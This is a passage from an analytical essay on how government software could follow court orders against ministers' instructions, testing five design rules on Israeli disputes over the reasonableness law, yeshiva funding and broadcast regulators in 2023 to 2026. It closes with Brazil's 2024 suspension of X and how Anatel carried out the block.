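Hayut proposed that the court declare the amendment void and make no order for costs. She did not propose any instruction to ministers.

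### The law on the prime minister's incapacity

Two days later the High Court ruled on a second Basic Law amendment, which the Knesset had passed in March 2023. Israeli law had not specified who could declare a prime minister unfit to serve, or on what grounds. Netanyahu's coalition feared that the attorney general would declare him incapacitated for breaking his conflict-of-interest agreement, under which he had accepted restrictions while on trial. She denied planning this.

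Under the amendment, only the prime minister could declare his own incapacity, unless the cabinet and the Knesset both did so by large majorities and for medical reasons. The court held by six votes to five that the coalition had passed it to serve Netanyahu personally. The judges left the amendment in place but postponed its effect until after the next election, which was due by 27 October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court votes to delay implementation of Basic Law amendment*. The minority accepted that the motive may have been personal but did not think the petitioners had proved it was the main one.

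This ruling changed which law applied and, like the annulment, gave ministers nothing to carry out. It again exposed Netanyahu to a declaration of incapacity. Petitioners were already asking the court to order the attorney general to make one, and such an order would have required an official to act.

### What the government did next

The Jewish Chronicle headed its report on the first judgment *Netanyahu's Likud party said the decision of the court was ‘unfortunate’*. In September Karhi had only answered a question with a question, but after the second ruling he went much further than the party and called both rulings "null and void", as The Times of Israel's *Ministers slam High Court for delaying recusal law* reported. He argued that rulings that contradict Basic Laws are invalid. This is a stronger claim than a refusal to obey, because it denies that such rulings are binding at all.

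After the second ruling, JNS reported that the government still held that the court had no authority over Basic Laws. The government did not formally refuse to comply, and because no order was addressed to ministers, they had little to refuse. The country's attention was on the war, and the coalition had already shelved the overhaul. The Israel Democracy Institute's article noted the irony that Levin had set out to limit the court's power over ordinary laws but had prompted it to establish a power over Basic Laws as well.

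The government's silence after the rulings is therefore weak evidence that it would have obeyed a command. The Deri case is better evidence, because the court required the prime minister to do something he did not want to do. But that order concerned one minister's job, and the coalition could replace him with a colleague from the same party. Obeying the orders on drafting ultra-Orthodox men into the army would do the coalition more political damage. It openly refused court orders in 2025 and 2026.

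## What would a court-bound system have done in Israel in 2023 and 2024?

The High Court never ordered ministers to do anything about the reasonableness law, either before its judgment of 1 January 2024 or in it. A system following any of the five rules would therefore have found no court order that conflicted with a minister's instruction, and would have done what the ministry told it to do. On this account, the rules would lead to different actions only once the court struck down a particular decision by a minister.

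That is nearly right, but replaying the dispute exposes a gap in the rules and shows that the date of such a ruling would have mattered.

### The reasonableness law

A system that follows the every-order rule could still treat an annulled law as valid. Suppose a ministry runs the official online collection of statutes, and a minister who shares Karhi's view that the ruling is "null and void" tells the system to keep showing the amendment as valid. No court order mentions the website, so the system finds no conflict and follows the minister. Nobody who wants a system to obey courts would accept that. Its designers could have it treat annulled laws as invalid even when no court has ordered anyone to act, but then someone would have to keep a list of those laws.

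Suppose a minister dismisses the head of a public agency and tells the payroll system to stop her salary. The High Court finds the dismissal unreasonable, quashes it and orders the ministry to keep paying her. The minister replies that the amendment is still valid and that the court had no right to rule.

If this happens in February 2024, the executive-first system stops the salary. The final-judgments system pays, because nobody can appeal a High Court judgment, although that system's designers would have to decide whether a possible rehearing counts as an appeal. The every-order system pays too. The conditional system also pays, because after the January judgment it would be hard to call the order plainly outside the court's powers. The suspend-and-refer system keeps paying if it receives the case before the first missed payment, but leaves the salary stopped if it receives the case later.

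In October 2023 the conditional system would have obeyed the minister rather than the court. That would have been correct under the text of the law, because the amendment was still in force and barred this kind of order. But the court annulled the amendment three months later, so the official would have lost her salary because of a clause that eight justices considered void. The every-order system would have paid her throughout, but it would have been obeying an order that the law then prohibited.

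Both versions are invented. The court gave one order to act in this period, which was to dismiss Deri. That order is no better as a test, because only Netanyahu could dismiss a minister. The conscription dispute is much more useful, because it involved orders that software could have carried out.

### Freezing the yeshivas' money

Israeli governments have exempted students at yeshivas (religious seminaries) from military service since 1949, when there were about 400 such students. In 1998 the High Court held that exemptions had become so numerous that only the Knesset could authorise them. It struck down the latest exemption law in 2017 but left it in force while the state repeatedly asked for more time. According to the Library of Congress' *High Court Rules That State Must Draft Yeshiva Students to the Military* (2024), the law expired on 30 June 2023 with nothing to replace it. Five days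 earlier the government had passed Resolution 682, instructing the army not to draft yeshiva students until 31 March 2024.

The Education Ministry meanwhile kept paying yeshivas for each student, and the attorney general accepted this while the resolution lasted. On 28 March 2024 she told the court that the authority to pay would end on 1 April. Netanyahu disagreed, arguing that the ministry could pay for any student who had not received a personal call-up order, and asked for 30 more days to settle the matter.

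That evening three justices issued an interim order barring payments from 1 April for students who had no exemption or valid deferral and had not reported for service since the law expired. The attorney general had suggested a short adjustment period, but the justices refused because they saw no legal basis for paying during it, according to Globes' *Court orders halt to state payments to haredi yeshivas* (2024). The order affected 1,257 yeshivas and 49,485 students, according to Jeremy Sharon's *In ‘historic’ step, High Court orders halt to yeshiva funds for students*. Some 371 yeshivas faced cuts of 30 to 70 per cent, and 31 of those faced even larger ones.

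The government came close to issuing a contrary instruction. The attorney general had allowed it to hire a private lawyer for the case, while she continued to represent the ministries. On 30 April the cabinet passed Resolution 1724, which declared that its lawyer's position was also the position of every ministry concerned, including Education. A deputy attorney general warned that, in practice, the ministries would then keep paying the yeshivas at about the old rate.

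But on 20 May the cabinet secretary told the court that the resolution no longer needed to be carried out, according to the Supreme Court of Israel's *בג"ץ 6198/23* (2024), its judgment of 25 June. In it, nine justices unanimously annulled Resolution 1724, required the state to act to draft the students, and extended the funding cut for as long as no law exempted them. They also found that the payments since July 2023 had been unlawful, but let the yeshivas keep the money, partly because repayment could have badly damaged them and partly because the ministry had relied on the attorney general's advice.

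### One yeshiva under five rules

A hypothetical yeshiva has 100 students, and the ministry pays 1,000 shekels a month for each. It makes each month's payment in the middle of the next month. Twenty students have served in the army or hold valid exemptions, and the interim order covers the other eighty. Early in May, the education minister relies on Resolution 1724 to tell the payment system to pay for all 100. This instruction is invented, but it is what the deputy attorney general feared.

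| Rule | Each payment before the judgment of 25 June | Each payment after it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive-first | Pays 100,000 shekels | Pays 100,000 |
| Final-judgments | Pays 100,000 | Pays 20,000, withholds 80,000 |
| Every-order | Pays 20,000, withholds 80,000 | Pays 20,000, withholds 80,000 |
| Conditional | Pays 20,000, withholds 80,000 | Pays 20,000, withholds 80,000 |
| Suspend-and-refer | Pays 100,000 unless the humans decide otherwise | Pays 100,000 unless the humans decide otherwise |

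The April and May payments fall before the judgment, so the final-judgments system pays out 160,000 shekels for excluded students before it starts to obey. Delay had a similar effect in a dispute over a budget transfer of roughly 800 million shekels. The Jerusalem Post reported that only 98 million was still unpaid when the court sent that transfer back to a Knesset committee in March 2026.

This case is easy for the conditional system because Netanyahu disputed what the funding rules meant but did not need to deny that the court could rule on them. The High Court's ordinary powers also include forbidding a ministry to act.

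The suspend-and-refer system, by contrast, works against the court, because the yeshiva is already receiving monthly payments. The humans who receive the case could still stop the payments. In Israel, the attorney general's interpretation of the law binds the executive until a court rules otherwise, so officials who follow her would side with the court against their minister.

Her position also makes the executive-first rule look less like a neutral default. Even apart from the court's order, a system built to follow the minister would have paid against legal advice that bound his ministry.

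### Which students, and whose records

To withhold the 80,000 shekels, the system has to know which eighty students the order covers. The ministry paid according to the numbers that yeshivas reported, and the government told the court that it had never required them to supply data on deferrals. The information was divided among several bodies:

| Information | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Which students are enrolled and attending | The yeshivas |
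| Who has an exemption or deferral, when it ends, and who has reported for service | The army, under the defence minister |
| How much each student is worth to the yeshiva | The Education Ministry |
| What the order covers and whether it is still in force | The court |

A minister who cannot override the payment system may therefore still defeat it by cutting off its data. If the army stops sending its records, the system needs a default for students whose status it doesn't know. If the system pays for them, the court's order fails. If it withholds the money, yeshivas also lose funding for students who have served. The court could order the army to hand over the records, but it would again depend on officials to obey.

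The state could evidently combine some of these records, because it gave the court a count of the affected students. In a later dispute over tax credits for yeshiva donors, the attorney general told the Tax Authority to match student records with military data. The authority began by requiring yeshivas to declare whether they had students who had failed to report, according to Israel National News' *The battle over yeshiva funding*. Declarations are quicker to arrange than data matching, but they rely on yeshivas to answer honestly even when doing so would lose them money.

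Even complete data would not be enough, because of how the ministry calculates the payments. It gives each student points: one for an ordinary student at a yeshiva for unmarried men, 0.6 for a student from abroad, and up to 2.5 for one who combines study with long military service. It then divides the total budget by the total number of points to find the value of a point. If software removed the excluded students and ran the same calculation again, and every yeshiva had the mix in the example, the total number of points would fall by four fifths and each remaining point would be worth 5,000 shekels instead of 1,000. The yeshiva would receive 20 times 5,000 shekels, the same 100,000 as before, even though on paper the system paid nothing for the eighty excluded students. To prevent this, somebody has to tell the software to keep the value of a point fixed.

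A court-bound system could also have misapplied the order's starting date. The order barred transfers from 1 April, but the ministry paid a month in arrears, so the money for March was due in mid-April. A system that read the order literally would have withheld it. In June the court explained that the ministry had been entitled to pay the March money in April. An unsure official could have asked the judges before then, and a court-bound system would need some way to do the same.

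### Orders to decide

These are problems of carrying out a reasonably clear order. The orders that followed were harder for software because they left ministers to decide the content.

The government did little to draft the students after June 2024, and the petitioners went back to court. On 19 November 2025 the High Court gave the government 45 days to draw up an "effective policy" of economic and civil measures against draft evasion, but did not choose the measures itself. The cabinet missed the deadline, then gave a team of ministers 30 days to make recommendations, and the team missed its deadline too. The Supreme Court of Israel's *The Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. Minister of Defense* (2026), decided on 26 April, records that the government had taken no real steps. Its lead author, Sohlberg, had denied in 2024 that the court could review Basic Laws at all, so the dispute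 over enforcing conscription did not simply follow the earlier division among the justices.

The same judgment of November 2025 required the state to bring criminal proceedings against ultra-Orthodox evaders at a rate no lower than for other evaders. In just over a year, military police operations had led to 123 arrests, only 17 of them from the ultra-Orthodox group concerned, although about 80 per cent of the 76,000 evaders were ultra-Orthodox. Software can measure the arrest rates, but if it were programmed only to equalise them, it could cut arrests of other evaders from 106 to about four without arresting any more ultra-Orthodox evaders. The court had also demanded real proceedings as quickly as possible, which rules out that solution, but somebody still has to decide whom to arrest and which police officers to send.

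In July 2026 the Knesset barred the arrest of ultra-Orthodox draft evaders for several months, and the High Court later annulled that law. Sharon reports in *High Court annuls Haredi draft-dodger arrest ban as unconstitutional violation of equality* that all nine justices found that the Knesset had broken its own procedures, and eight also found a severe violation of equality. The annulment lifted the ban but did not order any particular arrest, so it gave a court-bound system no more to execute than the reasonableness judgment had.

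In April 2026 the court moved closer to specific commands. It sorted state benefits into three groups and gave new orders only about the group for which officials expected conditions on eligibility to be practicable soon and highly effective. The responsible bodies had 21 days to decide how to make housing, daycare and after-school discounts depend on the recipient's status with the army. Ministers had 35 days to decide "whether and in what manner" to do the same for discounts on public transport and municipal tax, according to the instructions listed in the Supreme Court of Israel's order.

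An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Israel court orders gov’t to penalise ultra-Orthodox Jews who refuse draft*, described this as an order to cut the benefits. A system that relied on such a summary would have cancelled bus discounts that the court had left to the ministers. A system that read the order itself would have kept granting the discounts under all five rules. Even the instructions on daycare, which required adding a condition, left officials to write it.

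The High Court's ruling on discounts for national insurance contributions is an example of an order that software could carry out. The Jerusalem Post reported that the court itself ruled that students who had not settled their status with the army were ineligible, but allowed a transition period. In a notice of 15 April, *Implementation of the High Court decision* (2026), the National Insurance Institute announced that it would charge those students in full from 1 January. For a student without a job, this meant another 95 shekels a month. Given the army's data, software can apply that rule to each account. A minister who wanted the discount to continue would have to give an instruction that plainly contradicted the ruling, and the every-order system would refuse it.

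The Interior Ministry's director general declined to remove the municipal tax discount for haredi men evading conscription, citing the risk of poverty and the stability of local councils. The deputy attorney general, Gil Limon, replied that he could not defend this decision in court, according to Israel National News' *New economic blow on haredi men evading military conscription*. He added that the ministry had not put the question to a minister because it had been without one for ten months. Officials saw no professional obstacle to removing the public transport discount, but the two ministers responsible did nothing for months, as Israel National News' *Government delays revoking benefits for haredi draft dodgers* reported. By then the number of evaders had reached about 110,000.

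The ministers' freedom to refuse was limited. The Supreme Court of Israel had required them to explain any departure from their officials' advice, and it had warned against creating other funding channels to make up for lost benefits. But whether a minister has given adequate reasons for refusing is a question for lawyers and then for judges. A discount system that tried to answer it would be reviewing the minister's policy.

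Later in 2026 the government appointed Gideon Sa'ar interior minister. Within hours the High Court gave him 30 days to decide whether and how to put a condition on the municipal tax discount, and gave the finance and transport ministers 21 days to decide about fares. Arutz Sheva's *המכה הכלכלית הבאה על העריקים החרדים* noted that the judges had again avoided removing the benefits themselves. Sa'ar's ministry has since published draft rules on the tax discount, but they concern reservists whose army pay pushed them over the income limit, according to Israel National News' *New plan would protect reservists’ property tax discounts*.

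The court could add a default to such a deadline, for example that the discount lapses for evaders if the minister has not decided by the thirtieth day. A court-bound system could then carry out the default the next morning. But the judges would be choosing the measure themselves. In November 2025 they had said that this was the government's job, though they also warned that they might have to do more if the government kept breaking the law.

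## What happened when Israel's government formally refused a court order in 2026?

Ministers mostly responded to the conscription orders by delaying, but they went further in a dispute over broadcasting. On 5 July 2026 the cabinet voted unanimously not to recognise anything that a public regulator did under a High Court order. This was the most direct conflict so far between the court and the government, although no official ever had to choose between them.

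### Refusals before 2026

Levin had already resisted the court over the choice of its president. After Hayut retired in October 2023, he delayed electing her successor for more than a year by not holding a vote in the Judicial Selection Committee, which he chaired. The High Court ordered him to hold the vote, and in January 2025 the committee elected Isaac Amit president of the Supreme Court. Levin refused to recognise the appointment. Amit took office anyway, because a judge doesn't need the justice minister's recognition to hear cases. He led the panels in both broadcasting disputes of 2026.

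The cabinet created a more dangerous situation in March 2025, when it voted to dismiss Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet (Israel's internal security service). The High Court froze the dismissal. If the ministers had insisted on it, the service's staff would have had to decide whether Bar was still in charge, but he announced his own departure and left in June.

### A regulator with two councils

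The Second Authority for Television and Radio regulates Israel's commercial television channels and regional radio stations. Its fifteen-seat council had to decide whether to approve the sale of Channel 13 to a group of technology entrepreneurs. The group's leader was a prominent critic of the government, according to Sharon's *High Court annuls controversial government appointments to broadcast regulator*.

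In March 2026 the cabinet appointed a new council, with nine new members and six from the old one. The new chair, Yifat Ben Hai Segev, had been a witness in Netanyahu's criminal trial. Netanyahu voted for her even though his conflict-of-interest agreement barred him from any involvement in matters concerning witnesses. A week later the ministers repeated the vote without him, but they said the first vote was still valid and they were only trying to prevent malicious talk, Arutz Sheva reported. Two other new members had fiercely attacked channels they would now regulate. One of them had compared Channel 13's broadcasts to those of Islamic Jihad.

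Journalists, Channel 12's news company and several civic groups petitioned the High Court, arguing that the government wanted control of the council so it could stop the sale. Attorney General Baharav-Miara largely supported them and asked the court to send the matter back to the committee that vets appointments.

In May, after the state again asked for more time to reply to the petitions, Justice Stein, acting alone, barred the new council from meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli gov't to ignore Supreme Court freeze on media regulator* describes this as a temporary order. Six members of the old council then resigned, leaving seven, but the law requires two thirds of the fifteen seats, or ten, to be filled. With the new council unable to meet and the old one too small, nobody could approve the sale.

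On 17 June Amit, Stein and a third justice, Ruth Ronen, issued an interim order to break the deadlock. They froze the March appointments and told the old council to carry on until the final judgment. They also ruled that the members who had resigned would not count in determining whether the council had enough members. *How a High Court order on TV regulation escalated* (Bandel, 2026) reports that the justices found a "heavy suspicion" that the resignations were meant to defeat the court's earlier decisions. Some of those who resigned had also been seeking seats on the new council.

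Software could apply this ruling by treating the six as if they were still members, which gives thirteen out of fifteen, or by leaving them out of the total, which gives seven out of nine. Both methods meet the two-thirds requirement. But if two more members resigned, only the first would still meet it, because the first would give eleven out of fifteen and the second five out of nine. Globes' *Judges* (2026) reported that the ruling reduced the required number, which fits the second method better.

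### The government's case

Karhi and Levin proposed the decision of 5 July. Under it, the government would not recognise any decision, approval, appointment or action of the old council while, in the government's view, the council had too few members. If a media company later claimed that it had relied on the council, or that a deal had become irreversible, the government would reject the claim. *Israel spirals into unprecendented constitutional crisis* (Eichner, 2026) quotes the government's statement that decisions made under a ruling that contradicts the law "are void".

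The government argued, with some force, that seven fell short of the ten required by the Knesset's two-thirds minimum, and that a court cannot give a public body powers that the law withholds from it. Levin added that the rule of law binds judges too. The government could now cite a number in an ordinary statute, whereas in 2023 it had needed a theory about the status of Basic Laws to deny the court's authority.

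The minister's own side had helped to create the shortage of members. In his final judgment, Amit criticised the Communications Ministry for encouraging a coordinated wave of resignations after the court's first order. If the justices had applied the minimum strictly, a minister could have disabled the old council by persuading its members to leave. The court could have respected the wording of the statute by leaving both councils unable to act, but then nobody could have approved the sale. The petitioners said the ministers wanted that outcome.

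Even if the justices misapplied the statute, their order was not automatically void. A government that loses in court can ask for a rehearing or have parliament change the law. Under the cabinet's position, no order would be binding unless the cabinet agreed with the court's reading of the law. The order is also hard to dismiss as the work of the government's usual opponents on the court, because Stein had voted in 2024 to uphold the reasonableness amendment.

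In an interview reported in *Constitutional crisis* (Azulay, 2026), Karhi said the decision was meant for officials. People always ask whether officials would listen to the court or the government in a clash, he said, and the cabinet was telling officials that the court had acted illegally, that its action would soon be cancelled, and that they should not rely on it. He also thought the justices had expected no resistance, because the case was less prominent than a dispute over the head of the Shin Bet.

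The cabinet secretary, Yossi Fuchs, later claimed that ministers had not said they would disobey the court and had only expressed "sharp criticism", Sharon reported in *High Court annuls government’s appointments to broadcast regulator*. His account is difficult to reconcile with a decision that declared the council's acts void in advance, but it would matter to anyone running a ministry's software. A computer cannot act on criticism, so somebody would have had to decide whether the ministers meant what they said and turn the cabinet's decision into an instruction to a particular system.

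On 7 July, the three justices replied that public servants who act contrary to judicial decisions may, in appropriate cases, lose their personal immunity from civil lawsuits (Bandel, 2026, *High Court warns government*). Levin called the justices "the last of the dictators". Within two days, a minister had told officials not to rely on the order, and the court had warned them that they might have to pay damages for defying it. Software has no immunity to lose, so what it did would depend only on the rule its designers chose.

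### How the case ended

On 8 September the same three justices annulled the appointments of Ben Hai Segev and the two members who had attacked the channels. They held unanimously that Netanyahu had broken his conflict-of-interest agreement and that the vetting committee had not properly examined the two members' remarks. In Amit's view, the second cabinet vote did not fix the flaws in the first, because the ministers held it only days later and had not reconsidered anything.

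Amit and Ronen also sent the rest of the new council back for vetting. Stein disagreed with this part and noted that the government could appoint the two outspoken members again if they accepted suitable conflict-of-interest arrangements. Globes reported that the justices did not decide whether the government was trying to stop the sale of Channel 13. The old council was to stay in office until the government appointed a new one, according to ynet's *בג"ץ ביטל את מינוי מועצת הרשות השנייה* (2026).

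Karhi said the court had no authority to annul the appointments. But the old council had not yet decided on the sale, so the government had no approval to reject. As Sharon put it, the threat was never realised. The government's restraint therefore proves little, because nobody knows whether ministry officials would have treated an approval as valid, and the cabinet never had to repeat its refusal with a company's money at stake.

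### A licensing register under five rules

Suppose the Communications Ministry runs an automated register of broadcasters and their owners, and a sale takes effect only when the register lists the new owner. On 20 July the old council approves the sale of Channel 13 and files its approval. Relying on the cabinet's decision, Karhi has ordered that the register reject everything the council files. The register, the approval and the order are invented.

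| Rule | Approval filed on 20 July | Approval filed after 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Executive-first | Rejects | Rejects |
| Final-judgments | Rejects | Accepts |
| Every-order | Accepts | Accepts |
| Conditional | Accepts | Accepts |
| Suspend-and-refer | Keeps the old owner until humans decide | Keeps the old owner until humans decide |

The final-judgments system rejects the first approval because the order of 17 June was only an interim one. It accepts the later approval because the September judgment kept the old council in office, provided that the system also applies that judgment to the relaxed rule on numbers. Its designers would also have to decide whether it reopens old cases, such as the approval it rejected in July. If it doesn't, the council has to file again, and by then the buyers may have given up.

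The every-order system accepts both approvals only if it detects a conflict. The June order concerned the two councils and did not command anybody to register a sale. A system that searches for a command addressed to the register would find none and would follow the minister. The official website of statutes had a similar problem with annulled laws. To avoid this problem, designers would need to add an instruction to treat a public body's actions as valid when a court allows the body to take them.

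This case is a closer call for the conditional system than the yeshiva payments were. The system's rule depends on whether the court plainly lacked the power to make the order. A computer can easily compare seven with ten, and checking the order against the wording of the statute would support Karhi's position, but that check tests only whether the court was right. A reasonable lawyer could argue that the High Court's power to give orders to state authorities covers keeping a regulator in operation while officials are trying to disable it. The system should therefore accept the approval, though a system that treated every legal error as an excess of power would reject it.

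The suspend-and-refer system again helps the minister, because the sale would be a change. If the buyers' offer expired while officials were considering the case, Karhi would win without anyone deciding in his favour. The right response is less obvious when a radio station's licence is about to expire and the old council has renewed it. The station has to close if the system leaves the register unchanged, but keeping it on the air would in effect accept the renewal.

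### Appointments without a signature

A second dispute that autumn concerned the council of Israel's public broadcaster, which is separate from the Second Authority. A search committee proposes the members and the communications minister signs their appointments. The council had been below its legal minimum of seven members for two years and could not make legally required decisions, such as choosing a new director-general.

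The search committee had recommended appointing one new member and reappointing three existing ones. In May 2026 the High Court ruled that Karhi had unlawfully dismissed the committee's chair, a retired judge. The vetting committee approved all four candidates, but Karhi rejected them in June. One of his objections was that a candidate had taken part in demonstrations and criticised the government's policies, although under the law this alone does not disqualify anyone.

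On 24 September three justices, including Amit, unanimously gave Karhi seven days to sign the four appointments. If he did not, the appointments would take effect through the judgment itself, Globes reported. The justices held that the minister had very little discretion over these appointments, because the law was meant to protect the broadcaster from political influence. One of the three, Gila Canfy-Steinitz, had voted to uphold the reasonableness amendment, as Stein had.

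Karhi announced three days later that he would not extend the members' terms. He pointed out that under the law the minister "may" extend them, and concluded that the order had no force. He added that any act that followed from it would one day be cancelled retroactively, as the government had decided about the Second Authority, according to Srugim's *קרעי נגד דרישת היועמ"שית* (2026). Under the judgment, his refusal could delay the appointments only until 1 October.

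The justices' self-executing order was a legal counterpart to automation. It made the official's act unnecessary, whereas software can perform the act when an official refuses. The two also complement each other. A judgment can make someone a council member, but it can't add her to the payroll or give her access to the council's files, as software can. In some legal systems, software can't make a decision that the law reserves for an official, but after 1 October no such decision remained. A system that kept the list of members would only have had to record the change that the judgment had already made.

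This default was easy to write because the search committee had already chosen the people, so the justices did not need to find or compare candidates. When the justices set deadlines for ministers to decide on transport and tax discounts, no other body had chosen a measure that could take effect if the ministers did nothing.

The appointments still left the broadcaster's council with only six members, one short of the minimum it needed to function, as Kikar HaShabbat's *"טיעוני קש"* (2026) reported. The council could not replace the director-general, whose term was due to end on 6 November. The justices therefore issued an interim order extending his term until 60 days after the council is able to choose a director-general.

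If Karhi instructed the broadcaster's staff system to ignore both parts of the ruling, a final-judgments system would still recognise the four council members, because their appointments rest on a final judgment. But on 6 November it would remove the director-general, because only an interim order keeps him in his post. The broadcaster would then have no director-general and a larger council that could not meet. The every-order and conditional systems would keep him. The suspend-and-refer system would keep him if leaving things as they are means leaving him at work, but would remove him if it means leaving the date in his contract unchanged.

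### Ways round a court-bound system

An official who wants to defeat a court does not have to give the computer an instruction that it will refuse. He can cut off its data, as the yeshiva payments showed, and the disputes over appointments add several other methods:

- He can do nothing. Levin did not hold a vote on the court's president, and the public broadcaster went two years without a working council. Software can apply a default if a judge has set one, but it cannot elect a president of the court or find a seventh council member.
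- He can encourage people to resign. Software can apply the court's new way of counting members, and so keep a shrunken council in operation for a time. It cannot make anyone serve, and if enough members leave, no method of counting will produce a council that can discuss the sale of a television channel.
- He can announce in advance that the government will not recognise the results. A court-bound register would still record the sale. But a buyer who expects a later government to cancel the deal may not want to pay for the channel, and a bank may not want to lend him the money. The threat can work on them even if every computer in the ministry follows the court.
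- He can withhold a signature. This is the easiest method to defeat, because a judgment can replace the signature and software can carry out the steps that normally follow it. The court still has to be willing to write the order in that form.

Software could not remedy the resignations. It could limit the effects of inaction and non-recognition inside the government's own systems, but it could not supply the missing decisions or reassure private companies. Resignations, inaction and non-recognition also give a court less to forbid than an open instruction would. A resignation is usually lawful, and the justices formed their "heavy suspicion" only after comparing the dates and reading sworn statements from Karhi and the members who had left. A system that checked only for instructions contradicting an order would not have detected a problem.

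### After the election of October 2026

Israel voted on 27 October. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, according to The Straits Times' *Netanyahu bloc finishes in lead but short of majority* (2026). That was down from 64 in 2022 and short of the 61 needed for a majority. The opposition bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, won 48, and two Arab-led parties won the other 19.

The result makes it harder for Karhi to keep his promise, made after the September judgment, that a new right-wing coalition would restrict the court's power to annul laws and government decisions, because such a law would need votes from outside the bloc. The law would also get round a court-bound system more thoroughly than any of the methods above. If the Knesset validly removed the court's power to make a certain kind of order, the system would have no such orders to obey. If the court then annulled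 the law, the argument about who has the last word would start again.

Channel 13's *סערה סביב החלטת הממשלה שלא לציית לבג"ץ* (2026) reported that Eisenkot and Naftali Bennett, another opposition leader, condemned the cabinet's July vote, and that Bennett said it would lead to anarchy. A government led by either of them could withdraw the decision. But their bloc has no majority without the Arab-led parties, and Bennett and a second party leader in the bloc have pledged not to govern with those parties, according to The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026). Eisenkot has also refused to serve under Netanyahu.

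President Isaac Herzog will ask one of the leaders to form a government after he receives the official results on 4 November. That person will have 28 days, which can be extended by 14. If they fail, Herzog can turn to up to two others before Israel has to vote again. Netanyahu stays on as caretaker prime minister until someone forms a government, according to Financial Express' *Israel Election Results 2026 Live Updates* (2026). If the old council of the Second Authority approves the sale of Channel 13 during that time, the government will have to decide whether to act on its July vote.

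## What did Brazil's Supreme Court order against X, and who carried it out?

Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the suspension of X after the company refused to block nine accounts, pay its fines or name a representative in Brazil. Anatel passed the order to internet providers, and users began to lose access within hours.

### Nine accounts

The dispute grew out of a police inquiry into suspected incitement to crime and obstruction of a criminal investigation. According to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Decision PET 12404*, on 8 March 2024 social media profiles announced a project to expose federal police officers working on the court's cases.

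*Voto*, the opinion Moraes (2024) later submitted to the First Panel, gives his account of what followed. He was defending his own order, but he quoted the court's delivery records and X's public statements at length.

On 7 August he gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, one of them a teenager. X also had to hand over the account holders' registration details and preserve their posts. The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about 8,900 dollars) a day. Google and Meta also received blocking orders and met their deadlines. X received its order by email on 12 August and did not comply.

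After Moraes imposed the fine, the court struggled to find anyone at X to notify. A court officer called the number listed for the company's legal representative, asked its lawyers for help and learned that the representative had left. The company named his successor but gave only an email address for her. She had not replied when the officer returned the warrant undelivered.

On the evening of 16 August the court notified one of X's lawyers instead. X had 24 hours to block the accounts, or its administrator in Brazil would face a fine of 20,000 reais a day, arrest and removal from her post.

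The next day X announced it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, although people in Brazil could still use the network. It called the orders secret censorship and said its Brazilian employees had no control over what the platform blocked. It also complained that the court had not heard its appeals. This complaint had some basis. The First Panel had just rejected an appeal in a similar case, ruling that X had no standing to contest blocks on other people's accounts.

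With the office closed, the court would have nobody in Brazil to notify or punish. Moraes treated the closure as an attempt to keep disobeying, and on 28 August he gave Elon Musk and X's companies 24 hours to name a new representative or face suspension of the network. The court delivered this demand in a post on X. A petition called this method unprecedented, according to the court's summary.

By 20:08 on 29 August the court had received no answer. Later that night X issued a statement that Brazil's prosecutor general, Paulo Gonet, considered a refusal. Gonet advised the court to go ahead with the suspension. He argued that a company may appeal against a court order but may not scorn it, and he cited a press report that Musk had obeyed hundreds of removal orders from the governments of India and Turkey.

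### What the order of 30 August required

Moraes ordered the suspension the following day. His order had four main parts:

- The block. X was to stop operating throughout Brazil immediately. Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, had to take all the necessary steps at once and report to the court within 24 hours.
- Three conditions for lifting it. X had to comply with every order in the case, pay its fines and name a representative in Brazil. The fines had reached 18.5 million reais by then, according to the German broadcaster DW.
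- A fine on users. Any person or company that kept using X by technical tricks would owe 50,000 reais a day. Moraes gave the example of a VPN, a service that hides a user's location by sending traffic through a server elsewhere.
- Instructions to other companies. Apple and Google had five days to remove X and several VPN apps from their app stores. The same item told internet providers, telephone companies and the operators of Brazil's main data lines to obstruct the use of X.

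Moraes suspended the fourth part later that day, so that these companies would not go to unnecessary trouble if X gave in. The court's direct instruction to the internet providers was then no longer in force, so the block depended on the notice they received from Anatel, the regulator.

When the First Panel voted on 2 September, Moraes asked his four colleagues to confirm only the block and the fine on users. He had also reworded the fine to cover conduct meant to evade the court's decision by fraud. Azedo (2024), in *Turma do Supremo endossa medidas contra Musk*, reported that Moraes said only people and companies trying to get around the order risked being fined.

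The panel confirmed the decision unanimously, but Justice Luiz Fux had a reservation about the fine. The news site Brasil de Fato quoted him as saying that the decision should not indiscriminately affect people and companies that had taken no part in the case.

### How the block reached users

Anatel's *Guia sobre Bloqueio de Sites, Aplicativos e Conteúdos na Internet*, a guide for judges and prosecutors written after the X case, describes the usual procedure:

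1. The court sends its decision to Anatel, which examines whether the companies can technically carry it out.
2. Anatel forwards the decision to the telecommunications companies and answers their questions.
3. Each company blocks the site on its own network.
4. Anatel tests whether people can still reach the site and, if necessary, asks the companies for proof that they have blocked it.

Anatel can't block a site itself, because it does not run any networks.

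The first two steps required some interpretation in the X case. According to the guide, judges should list the web addresses they want blocked, preferably in a machine-readable file. Moraes's order listed no addresses. It suspended the company X Brasil, which had told the court in an earlier filing that it had no power over the platform. Nobody seems to have doubted that he meant the social network, but somebody still had to turn the company's name into a list of addresses to block.

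The order then had to reach a very large number of companies. There is no known count for X, but A Gazeta do Acre's *Bets sites ilegais começam a ser desativados saiba quais são* (2024) reports that Anatel notified 20,000 telecommunications companies when it had illegal betting sites blocked in October 2024. The X order probably went to a similar number. These companies were used to handling court orders. In a presentation to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, Martins noted that they keep dedicated infrastructure for them and receive about 48,000 requests for information a month.

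Internet providers usually block a site by changing their DNS (domain name system), which looks up the numerical IP address of a site's server when someone types in the site's name. They stop the DNS from giving out the blocked site's address, and the user sees an error message or a notice that the site is blocked.

This method can block only whole sites. Most traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see that a customer is connecting to X but not whose posts the customer is reading. Brazilian law also forbids providers from inspecting the content of customers' traffic. Providers therefore could not have blocked just the nine accounts Moraes originally wanted removed. Only X could do that, and once it refused, the providers could enforce the court's order only by blocking all of X.

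The block took effect gradually from the early hours of Saturday 31 August, less than a day after the order, Diario de Los Andes' *El Supremo de Brasil confirma la suspensión de X* reported. It was gradual because each company blocked X on its own network. Access also returned gradually in October, when Anatel announced that the time needed to restore it would depend on the measures each provider had used.

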